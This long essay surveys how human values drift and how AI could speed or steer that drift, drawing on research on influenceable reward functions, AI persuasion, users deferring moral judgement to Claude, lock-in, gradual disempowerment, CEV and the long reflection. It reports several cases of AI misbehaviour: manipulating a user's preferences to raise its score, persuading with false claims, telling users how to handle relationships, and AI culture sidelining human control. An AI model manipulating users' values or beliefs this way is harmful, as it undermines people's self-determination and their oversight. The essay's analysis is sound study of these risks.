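Nesov would want to know how the change came about. If the descendants followed reasons that we would also accept given enough time, then our own values support the change. If they understand everything we do and simply want something else, he would call it a loss, however happy they are. This seems the most accurate description of the case, but it means he has to accept that a Roman could say the same about us with as much justification, and that there may be no further fact to settle who is right.

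Lewis would probably say that the descendants had abandoned the Tao. A moral realist with less faith in tradition would have to admit that they might have discovered that favouring one's own children is a mistake.

Cohen's principle would have given the last devoted parents some reason to keep their way of loving, even if the shared nurseries were slightly better for children. Anyone who follows the principle accepts that children may be slightly worse off as a result. By 2400, the same principle would give people some reason to keep the nurseries, because the nurseries would then be the existing practice.

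Carlsmith's standards would let today's parents promote parental love by arguing for it, writing novels about it and bringing up children who feel it, but not by rewiring people who don't. The parents therefore couldn't guarantee that it would last.

Soares faces the most awkward choice. If the process that led to the nurseries was healthy, he should accept the result, even if it ends something he loves. If he decides that no healthy process could have led there, he is judging the future by our values after all.

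## How could AI alter the way values change?

Until now, values have spread through human efforts such as preaching, writing novels, raising children and conquest, so large changes have usually taken generations. AI systems can already hold persuasive conversations with millions of people at once, and more capable ones might help people edit their desires directly. An AI built to serve people's values would then be helping to change them, and the change from devoted parents to shared nurseries might take decades instead of centuries.

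### Feedback between people and AI

In February 2026 a LessWrong contributor argued that value change could go badly even if researchers learn how to make AI do what people want. He imagines an AI far more capable than any human that serves whatever humanity values and keeps studying people to find out what that is. But the AI also writes people's stories, teaches their children and designs their drugs, so it influences the values it is studying. He compares this to a self-driving car programmed to drive wherever a weathervane on its front points, even though the car's movement also turns the vane.

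He expects people to choose many of the changes themselves. Drugs such as Ozempic already let people weaken an appetite they don't want. Genetic engineering might let them remove their tendency to dehumanise enemies, and most people might vote for that. The AI would help them carry out the decision and then serve the altered population, whose next decision might go further.

At present, he says, the inherited part of human values hardly changes, and it pulls people back after each cultural fashion. Gene editing would remove this restraint. In his example, a craze for blue cheese leads parents to give their children an inborn love of it, which the children then pass on. Parents could also change how faithful their children are in love or how many strangers they care about.

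A simple model shows how such a loop could behave. Let x be the distance one value has moved from its present position. In each round of influence between people and AI,

next x = c·x + a random change of typical size 1.

If human nature pulls people part of the way back, c is between 0 and 1. If people and AI amplify each other's enthusiasms, c is above 1, and if they overcorrect, c is negative.

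| c | Behaviour | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Settles near the present value | About 2.3, however long it runs |
| −0.9 | Swings from one side to the other | About 2.3, however long it runs |
| 1 | Wanders without limit | 10 after 100 rounds, 32 after 1,000 |
| 1.1 | Runs away | An early movement of 1 grows to about 14,000 after 100 rounds |

Gene editing would raise c towards 1 by removing the pull of human nature. The contributor suspects that values would wander in this way, across perhaps a billion dimensions, until they reached some arbitrary set that locked itself in. He puts the chance of this at roughly 50%, though he has no data to support the figure.

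People might, after careful thought, endorse every step in a change of values. If each step replaced a random 2% of what they valued, only 13% of their original values would be left after 100 steps, and nobody could point to the step at which the change had gone too far.

### Would a capable AI prevent this?

Several readers replied that a superintelligent AI would foresee the problem. One asked whether it would let the future become a worthless jumble, and suggested that it could at least cure some diseases, set up a system to stop people from building another such AI, and switch itself off. The same reader thought the AI should immediately lock in people's terminal values, because new facts give nobody a reason to change them, but leave instrumental values free to change as people learn.

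The contributor answered that the AI would be serving the people alive at the time. If they wanted to change themselves again, an AI that refused for the sake of the society that first built it would be imposing value lock-in. He also doubted that anyone could sort human values neatly into terminal and instrumental ones. Some people even want to change their terminal values. Many Christians, for example, want to become better Christians for its own sake. He thinks designers could probably solve the problem if they worked on it before building the AI, but he offers only a tentative remedy.

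Foresight helps only if the AI has a reason to act on it. An AI that serves present wishes could accurately predict the whole sequence of changes and still assist with each one, whereas one that serves what people in 2026 would want on reflection would have a reason to stop the sequence, but might have to overrule everyone alive in 2100. The objection therefore succeeds against some designs, and the contributor is right that choosing between designs comes first.

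Another reader doubted that values would drift at all, arguing that if people change their values only to remove contradictions, they will eventually run out of contradictions and their values will stabilize. The contributor replied that skirt lengths go up and down without anyone having found a contradiction. That is true of fashion, but it is unclear how much of morality changes in the same way.

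### Which preferences should count?

The same problem arises when a single person's wishes change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Researchers usually model what a person wants as a fixed reward function, which scores each of the AI's actions. In the paper's model, the reward function can change over time, and the AI's actions can change it.

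In their simplest example, Bob naturally dislikes conspiracy theories. Each day an AI can either leave him alone or show him some, which turns him into a believer. If it leaves him alone for a day after that, he goes back to disliking them. When he dislikes the theories, he rates being left alone at 10 and being shown them at −100. As a believer, he rates being left alone at −100 and being shown them at 100.

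Over three days, the totals depend on which of Bob's preferences the designers decide to count.

| Preferences that count | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him theories | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Those he has on each day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show him theories |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 | Show him theories |

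If his current preferences count each day, the AI accepts one bad day in exchange for two good ones. If his final preferences count, the AI has reason to convert him even when there is only one day, because once converted he will approve of what it did. Konkvistador made much the same complaint about people who approve of the moral changes that formed them.

Counting initial preferences protects Bob only because he started out disliking the theories. If he had started as a believer, the AI would score 300 by keeping him one, and would push him back if he began to doubt. The rule can also make people miserable. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that acts on his initial preference turns him into a poet and keeps him at it long after he wants to stop.

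Carroll and colleagues use the same scores in another example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she scores a nudge at −100, and once she has energy she scores it at 100. Many people would trust the energetic Diana, even though they may think the natural Bob is the better judge in his case. Others would say that the AI should respect Diana's wish to be left in peace while she is tired. Anyone who wants the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone needs a rule that considers more than the scores and how they change, because these are identical in the two cases.

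Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules in all. Besides the three in the table, an AI could:

- use the preferences the person would have developed without it;
- satisfy the person's current preferences, but only in ways that leave their natural development unchanged;
- look only one step ahead;
- treat one set of preferences as correct, as coherent extrapolated volition does;
- act only if every self the person could become would be at least as well off as with no AI, by that self's own standards.

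The last rule, which sounds safest, would make the AI leave both Bob and Diana alone. Carroll and colleagues concluded that every rule either risks influence that people would not want or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They suspect that no straightforward solution exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage, even without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

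Carroll and colleagues use invented examples, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, which real systems would have to learn. The problem also applies to current systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to counting each day's preferences, and that the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers resembles counting final ones.

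### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on how well today's AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

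In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8 points. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they moved opinion by about 10 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average gift by about 21p and professional fundraisers increased it by 7p.

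The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and persuaded no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell when their partner was making things up.

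When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can change what people say and do in the short term, but not that a conversation changes anyone's character.

They are even weaker evidence about terminal values. Suppose a woman starts to support a housing policy after reading 37 claims about rents. She may still want what she wanted before, which is for her children to be able to afford a home. In Yudkowsky's model, the AI has changed her probabilities but not her utility function. If the claims were false, the AI has misled her about how to get what she wants, which could do great harm without any value drift. Similarly, Bob's conversion may be mostly a change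 in his beliefs, because Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can reflect a person's beliefs and emotions as well as their tastes.

Researchers could look for a deeper change by correcting the false claims and seeing whether her old opinion returned. If it did not, they would still have to rule out stubbornness, since people can keep an opinion after losing their reasons for it. They could also ask her, before and after the conversation, what she would give up for her children's housing. Policy opinions and donations alone can't show whether people's ends have changed or only their means. The participants also had only a few conversations, whereas many people now talk to an assistant every day. Nobody knows whether small effects accumulate over years.

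### Asking an assistant what is right

AI could change people's values without having to win an argument if people ask it what to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They used other AI models to rate the conversations so that no person had to read private messages. One category covers users who hand moral judgements to the assistant. In a mild case, a user might occasionally ask for its opinion. In a severe one, they might say it is the only ethical guide they trust.

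Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some conversations the assistant called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user cared about.

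Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the risk had become real. They found users who had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed (0.048% of conversations) and users who regretted sending messages it had written for them (0.018%). They found no case in which a user had clearly made a value judgement that conflicted with their own values. But they could see only single conversations, and a user who has adopted an assistant's moral views has no reason to come back and complain. The finding therefore neither rules out a gradual change in values nor provides evidence of one.

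Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with at least a moderate risk also got more approval than average. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over their judgement. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't say whether the assistant had changed or different people were sending in ratings. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

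### One adviser for everyone

If millions of people consult the same few systems, their views might also become more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which writing with a language model shifted people's opinions, and others in which using one reduced the variety of opinions in a group. They note that most of this evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, and that it usually covers only the AI's influence on people. People also influence the models, because companies train them on what people write and prefer.

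Qiu and colleagues model a group of people estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and reports an overall opinion to an AI, which combines the reports and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their strengthened opinions to the AI, which counts the evidence again.

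Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 would mean taking it at face value. With n people, each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

n·λ₁·λ₂.

If this number is 0.9, each repetition adds less than the one before, and each piece of evidence eventually counts about ten times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). People become overconfident, but new observations still lead them to the truth. If the number is 1.1, a chance error in the first round carries about 117 times its original weight after 50 round trips. New evidence can't outweigh the growing error, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never settle on the truth. With 100 people, this happens even if everyone gives what they hear only 0.11 of its full weight, since 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 is about 1.2.

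Qiu and colleagues point out that trust probably falls as groups grow, so an AI with hundreds of millions of users may not cross the threshold as easily as it seems. People also check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than their users. The model fits moral questions less well than factual ones, because it assumes a correct answer that everyone is trying to find. Double counting could lock a society into a moral mistake if there are moral truths, and could still make everyone confident of an arbitrary shared view if there are none.

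Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from an internet debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the whole group's opinions. On one topic, the group began in two opposing camps and almost completely agreed after 200 rounds. The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but it is weak evidence of how real people behave, because the simulated people all ran on the same model and were told how far to trust the authority.

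Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions were released, and stayed lower. In some cases, however, variety increased over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. The drops fit the hypothesis, but the measure is indirect. People might send more similar messages because a new model is especially good at certain tasks, while still disagreeing about moral questions.

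Hanson thinks selection works only if cultures differ, so even a modest loss of variety would matter to him. If children everywhere asked the same assistant about their duties, they would all make the same mistakes at the same time.

### Culture without human carriers

In the cases so far, machines may influence values, but people still hold them. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), consider a culture that no longer needs people to sustain it. Stories, customs and beliefs have always depended on humans to create, repeat and pass them on. As in Hanson's account, this dependence favoured useful practices and limited the damage from harmful ones. People could also steer their culture somewhat through schools, criticism and decisions about what to publish.

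The printing press and the camera changed how culture spread, but a person still had to write the book or make the film. AI could take over every stage of making and spreading culture, including choosing what to pass on. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons why people might let this happen. AI companions can offer unlimited patience and affection, AI stories are cheap and fit each reader's tastes, and anyone who refuses to use AI may be left out once most conversation passes through AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI. If teams that leave value judgements to the AI get more done, such teams could spread even though their members would not endorse the results.

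Selection would then begin to favour ideas that machines can easily understand and reproduce. An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models learned from those texts. A few lines of text can now make unrelated models imitate Sydney. But companies modify their public models to stop this, so human choices still strongly affect which patterns survive.

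The formula that related sounding kind to doing good also suggests why the loss of control could be hard to notice. Suppose a cultural item's success depends on how much it benefits people, with weight w, and on how easily machines can reproduce it, with weight 1 − w. If the two qualities are independent and vary equally, the correlation between success and benefit is 0.99 when w is 0.9, 0.71 when w is 0.5, and 0.11 when w is 0.1. Culture could therefore keep serving people fairly well until machines had most of the influence, and then deteriorate quickly. The model overstates how well culture serves people now, since they already spread plenty of things that are bad for them.

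*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but matters less. The paper compares this to the situation of some Indigenous peoples in North America, who now produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before but have little influence on the states they live in. In the worse outcome, culture changes too fast for people to understand, and AI systems use people as a resource in disputes that people can't follow. Even if human tastes still decide what succeeds, AI could find ideas that exploit human weaknesses faster than societies could learn to resist them. Selection would then be strong again, which Hanson might welcome, but it would not favour what is good for people.

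The essay *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for sharing an assumption, sometimes unstated, that AI technology will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption is doubtful, because AI companies need customers, electricity and governments that tolerate them. Parents who noticed that their children were learning morality from a machine might stop paying for it or demand a ban. But they would have to notice while they still had enough influence to act, and in the milder outcome they might be enjoying more art, company and advice than ever before.

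## Could careful reflection guide moral change?

Carroll and colleagues found that an AI can go wrong by serving either the wishes people have now or the wishes they end up with. It could instead act on what people would want if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Or people could do the thinking themselves and use their conclusions to guide how their society's values change. Both approaches require someone to decide what counts as thinking carefully.

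### What humanity would want

The best-known proposal for an AI of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

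Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. If Fred wants a diamond, he might learn where it is by knowing more and see easier ways to reach it by thinking faster. The third condition deals with wishes that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The AI looks into his mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. His volition therefore doesn't include the murder. The last condition is needed because people form their views partly by arguing with each other, so the AI should not extrapolate each person in isolation.

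The AI then looks for agreement among billions of extrapolated people. It weighs how strong and clear their preferences are, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Ruling out a future takes less agreement than steering towards one. If there were an 80% chance that our distant descendants would treasure cheesecake for reasons we could not understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have. If people's extrapolated wishes don't agree on anything, the AI should shut down safely rather than invent an answer.

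Yudkowsky expects some agreement because more knowledge would settle the many disputes that are about facts. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while people who love everyone want much the same thing wherever they live.

One reader asked whether the AI would study past and present values and extend the trends. Yudkowsky answered that it would model individual minds and estimate what each person would think after learning more, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. CEV would therefore include the effects of wars or propaganda only if people wanted it to, unlike the AI that Konkvistador feared.

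But an imagined society can drift just as a real one can, because fifty imagined years of growing up together would also contain fashions, charismatic speakers and competition for status. Yudkowsky wants to include social influence because some of it makes people kinder, and he would let the AI ignore the kinds that people would not want to count. People's views about which influences to trust also come from their upbringing, and he accepts that the process has to start from those views. People can't leave it to their wiser selves to define wisdom, because the AI needs a definition of "wiser" before it can find those selves.

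The result might also be terrible. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious minds. Yudkowsky refused to rule this out with a list of rights, since he expected to get at least three in ten of them wrong. He suggested a "Last Judge" who might look at the predicted outcome and approve it or switch the AI off. But he also thought any good future was guaranteed to contain things that would horrify us, just as interracial marriage would have disgusted most abolitionists of 1800. The judge would have to decide whether a horrifying outcome was moral progress or a disaster, using the same values whose reliability is in doubt.

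Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a first step, which could replace itself with whatever system humanity turned out to want. He changed his mind about the rules for agreement while writing the essay, and warned that he might drop the idea within a year.

### The long reflection

Yudkowsky hoped that CEV might give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. The philosopher Toby Ord wants people to create such a breathing space for themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), he divides humanity's future into three stages. First, people bring the risk of destroying themselves down to a low level and keep it there. Next, they work out what kind of future would be best, a stage he calls the long reflection. They start creating that future only after that. The delay need not use up much of humanity's future. If humanity could last a billion years, a thousand years of thinking would take up a millionth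 of that time.

The long reflection would require institutions to keep the peace for centuries, protect unpopular opinions, and stop anyone from taking steps that later generations could not reverse, such as claiming other galaxies or redesigning human nature. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes the paradox that people may have to lock in some of the institutions and ideas that keep debate open in order to prevent values from becoming locked in. He treats a full long reflection as an ideal and hopes for a world that at least comes closer to it, with many cultures trying different ways of living.

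Hanson objected in 2021 that the plan would need a stifling world government. Many changes in ordinary life are too hard to undo. When young villagers moved to the cities, each could have moved back, but together they ended a way of life. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would have to interfere in far more than weapons and dangerous laboratories. Hanson also doubted that the reflection would ever end. People who grew up in an unchanging world of debate might come to see it as the proper way to live, and if ending it required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

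This objection is strong against a period of reflection that forbids all irreversible change, but much weaker against one that forbids only a few drastic steps. The milder version, however, lets moral values keep changing unguided while people reflect. A debate lasting 300 years would span about twelve generations, and the people who finished it might have quite different values from those who began it, for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Supporters of reflection therefore have to choose how much control to accept to keep drift out of the debate.

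### Who checks the philosophers?

The LessWrong user who blames most moral change on status games makes an exception for careful philosophical reasoning about what our values should be and where our moral beliefs are wrong. He calls this the one true form of moral progress, and asks how we could know that a change that came about any other way was for the better.

His question is about knowledge, so it doesn't show that other changes are bad. Drift can also lead to a fairer morality, which a philosopher could examine afterwards and approve. On this view, people have to check moral changes by reasoning about them, but the changes can have other causes.

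However, it is unclear how anyone would check the reasoning. Mathematicians can go through a proof line by line, but philosophers have no agreed test for whether a conclusion is true, and they can disagree about it even when they agree that the argument is careful.

Another user argued that the question "What should our values be?" may have no answer. "How many people live in Sweden?" is slightly vague, since someone has to decide exactly where the border runs and when a fetus becomes a person, but people can agree on reasonable definitions and then count. To answer the question about values, they would first have to define "should", and they would disagree about the definition and about the terms used in it. This user thinks people can make progress only on questions that two alien civilisations would answer the same way without communicating.

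The first user replied that this might be right but was overconfident, and that finding out whether it is right would take careful philosophical reasoning. That is fair, but it won't reassure someone who doubts that philosophers can settle such questions, because it relies on them to settle this one. A society that wanted philosophers to check its moral changes would also have to decide which philosophers to trust.

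### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If nobody can confirm that people's moral conclusions are right, it may be easier to judge how people reached them. The AI researcher Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways. She wants developers to make sure that AI systems don't cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

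In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) gives an example of value change in which Garry wants to love poetry before he is able to. He keeps reading, and eventually he does love it. Ammann calls this "aspiration", a term she borrows from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Garry guides his own change by acting on a dim sense of a value he hopes to acquire.

Ammann thinks legitimacy depends largely on self-determination. People should be able to shape their own values without others exercising arbitrary power over them, and they should remain able to notice mistakes and change again. Garry's love of poetry easily meets this standard. Suppose instead that a video app, designed to hold his attention, left him unable to enjoy anything longer than a minute. He never sought this change, he had no say in the design, and he may have lost the patience to discover what he is missing. An AI can also do harm by preventing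 change. If an assistant always suggests hobbies that suit a man's present tastes, he may never find out that he could have loved something else.

These criteria work best when somebody is influencing somebody else, so they are less helpful with the duty to cousins. Nobody manipulated the young people who left the village, but they didn't determine their own values either, and their children never had the chance to decide whether to keep the duty.

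One reader rejected Ammann's premise, arguing that the ends people truly endorse are, by definition, ones they don't want to change. The reader wrote that views about how to organise society should change, but that this only shows such views are not ends. On this view, people should work out their real ends and then keep them fixed.

Ammann considers a similar objection, that Garry may have wanted pleasure all along and merely discovered that poetry provides it, so only his means changed. Her main reply is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they had no concept of, so they can't already have held a view about those things, even a hidden one. She also describes a child who hates violence. Nothing in the child determines whether they will grow up to be a pacifist or to believe that only a powerful state can keep the peace.

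The reader could say that the child's end was always less violence, and that pacifism and a powerful state are two means to it. But a pacifist may refuse to use force even when force would prevent more violence, and for that pacifist, refusing has become an end in itself. The reader also admits that real people are too confused to have fixed ends and would first have to work out what theirs are. That takes reflection, which might change their ends, so the advice to keep them fixed comes too late to help.

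### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's considered values. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used at the US Capitol.

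The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about how the chatbot should answer. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the model responded with questions about meaningful choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", which might describe helping the girl find people with more life experience or helping her decide for herself. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

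Participants next read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues consider the second value wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the first in that situation, either because it captures what really mattered about the first or because it balances the first against other concerns. Where most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

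The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Suppose one person judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. If the researchers counted votes, A and D would tie with one each. With PageRank, each value passes on part of its score, usually 85%, to the values judged wiser than it. If B scores 1, then A scores 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57. D ranks higher because it was judged wiser than A, which had itself been judged wiser than B.

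Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would bring out the views of people with relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is one result about one value on one question, and the value came from only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

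About 89% of participants thought their value ended up in a fair position, even though others might have judged another value wiser, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The graph contained only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the one before.

Whether the arrows point towards wisdom is much less clear. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A harder test would be to show other participants an equally convincing story in which someone moves in the opposite direction. If most of them also called that person wiser, the arrows would mostly reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes. Agreement among Americans after a median of 15 minutes also does not show what people in Nigeria or China would say, or what anyone would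 say after a year.

Unlike CEV, a moral graph is something people can inspect, tracing any value in it back to the people who expressed it. However, it contains only what some human has already thought of. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new arrows for humans to check. But in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-argued champion debaters and participants rarely noticed its false claims, which suggests that people might approve of almost any arrow.

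*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) counts the moral graph among "thick models of value", which represent values in more detail than votes or slogans do. It proposes these models as a common language for aligning both institutions and AI systems.

### When reflection drives people apart

The participants agreed after a few minutes, but more thinking might have divided them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will put them far apart.

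People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good partly because these help with almost any goal. Future technology might provide so much of them that people would shift to pursuing what they want for its own sake. Someone who values only pleasure might then aim for a state of constant, featureless bliss. Someone who thinks a good life means satisfying one's preferences might see little value in that state, because a person in it would have hardly any preferences left.

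If there are no moral truths, it is hard to see why people would agree about such things. They could correct each other's factual errors and contradictions, but they would still have to decide how far to trust their intuitions and how much to value a simple theory. Even two people who became utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain should have them. Suppose the best future depends on 20 such questions, and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

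If there are moral truths, agreement is more likely, but people might not act on those truths. Forethought suggests that the truth could seem as strange to us as an argument for online privacy would have seemed to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. People might also prefer not to know it. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that enough reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers instead, but most people would still buy the present.

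The argument gives good reasons to doubt that people would agree completely, but it can't show how far apart they would end up, because nobody has reflected for a thousand years. It also sets a high standard for agreement, because Forethought thinks that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, so even small disagreements matter a great deal. Yudkowsky needed much less agreement, since he thought CEV might only give emergency aid and leave the rest to people's own decisions. People could agree that nobody should be tortured and still disagree about what to do with a distant galaxy.

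Forethought proposes bargaining as a fallback. If most people want a comfortable human society in the Milky Way and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere, the minority can have the other galaxies, and both groups get nearly everything they want. Groups can also combine their goals, so those who value bliss and those who value wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

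But trade helps least when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have little to offer each other. Threats are another danger. A man who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless someone who does care pays him. If he sometimes carried out such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of what the bargains achieved. Even if he never carried them out, compassionate people would lose resources to him. And if a few rulers held all the power, the best moral views might have nobody to bargain for them.

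MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. The arguments about trade and convergence have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This is a personal judgement, but it is low for someone who thinks bargaining is the most likely way to reach a very good future. Bargaining also does little for people who have nothing to trade. The grandmother who took in her cousin is dead, so the duty she believed in will count only if someone living wants to give something up for it.

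### One principle in place of many

Even if reflection led people to agree, it might do so by simplifying their values, much as competition or imperfect copying might. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He thinks this is the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire far-reaching goals that nobody intended, but people do it too. A woman who believes in taking in cousins, visiting the sick and feeding strangers might conclude that all three are ways of reducing suffering. If she then learns that her money would relieve more suffering abroad, she would send it there instead of using it to take in her cousin.

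One reason to think in this way is that people's separate rules often conflict or give no clear answer. Many would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. Yet they may also believe that killing with a lever is morally no different from killing by hand. A general principle might help them decide which of these judgements to give up. One LessWrong user asked why people couldn't go with whichever feeling was stronger at the time, as they usually do. They could, but their decisions might then depend on their mood or on who described the case to them.

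Another user doubted that a broader understanding should change what people value, since someone who loves a friend doesn't love him differently after learning how his cells work. A defender of the idea gave the example of someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, then realises that its atoms are constantly being replaced. It becomes hard for that person to say which gear they care about, and simpler to care about whichever gear drives the piston. The critic replied that the person has only discovered what they valued all along.

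Whether systematising is a loss or an insight depends on whether the critic's description fits. If the woman helped her cousin only because he was suffering, she has learned that strangers who suffer have the same claim on her, and she is right to count them. If she also helped him because he was her cousin, the principle leaves out part of what she cared about. She could test this by imagining that she sends £100 to a stranger because it would do him slightly more good than it would do her cousin. If she feels that she has wronged her cousin, the principle probably leaves out something she cares about. But the feeling might also be a habit that will fade, and the test can't distinguish that from a value that is being worn away.

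A preference for simple values also needs a limit because, as the critic pointed out, the simplest option is to have no values. One commenter thinks people should neither systematise their values completely nor preserve them all, and suspects that many who call themselves strict utilitarians have only let the part of their mind that argues suppress the rest. Another doubts that anyone can say how much to systematise without a theory of thought and morality that nobody yet has.

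The urge to systematise may itself be cultural. Another commenter suggested that modern, educated Westerners learned it from science and then applied it to morality. If so, a long reflection among people with this education might well end in agreement, since a few general principles leave less to disagree about than hundreds of particular duties. But if they all learned the habit in similar schools, their agreement would be weak evidence that the grandmother was wrong about her cousin.

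## How can people steer a process they do not understand?

Even careful people may never settle whether the grandmother was wrong about her cousin. Coherent extrapolated volition and the long reflection both depend on people's improved judgement, and Hanson's markets depend on an agreed measure of success. More cautious strategies assume that nobody understands how values change or can be sure which ones are right. These strategies are to keep old norms by default, make changes that can be undone, try many ways of living at once, or limit how far values can move.

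### Leaving old norms in place

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke argued that each person's stock of reason is small, so people do better by drawing on what nations have learned over centuries. A custom that has lasted many generations has at least not ruined the people who kept it, even if none of them can explain why it works. The apprentice who copies his master's brass screws benefits in the same way.

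The writer G. K. Chesterton made a similar argument in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer will not let him until he finds out what it is for. People now call this rule Chesterton's fence. For example, a villager might want to end the duty to support cousins because idle relatives live off hard-working ones. If he learned that the duty was the village's only insurance against a failed harvest, he might set up a relief fund before trying to end it.

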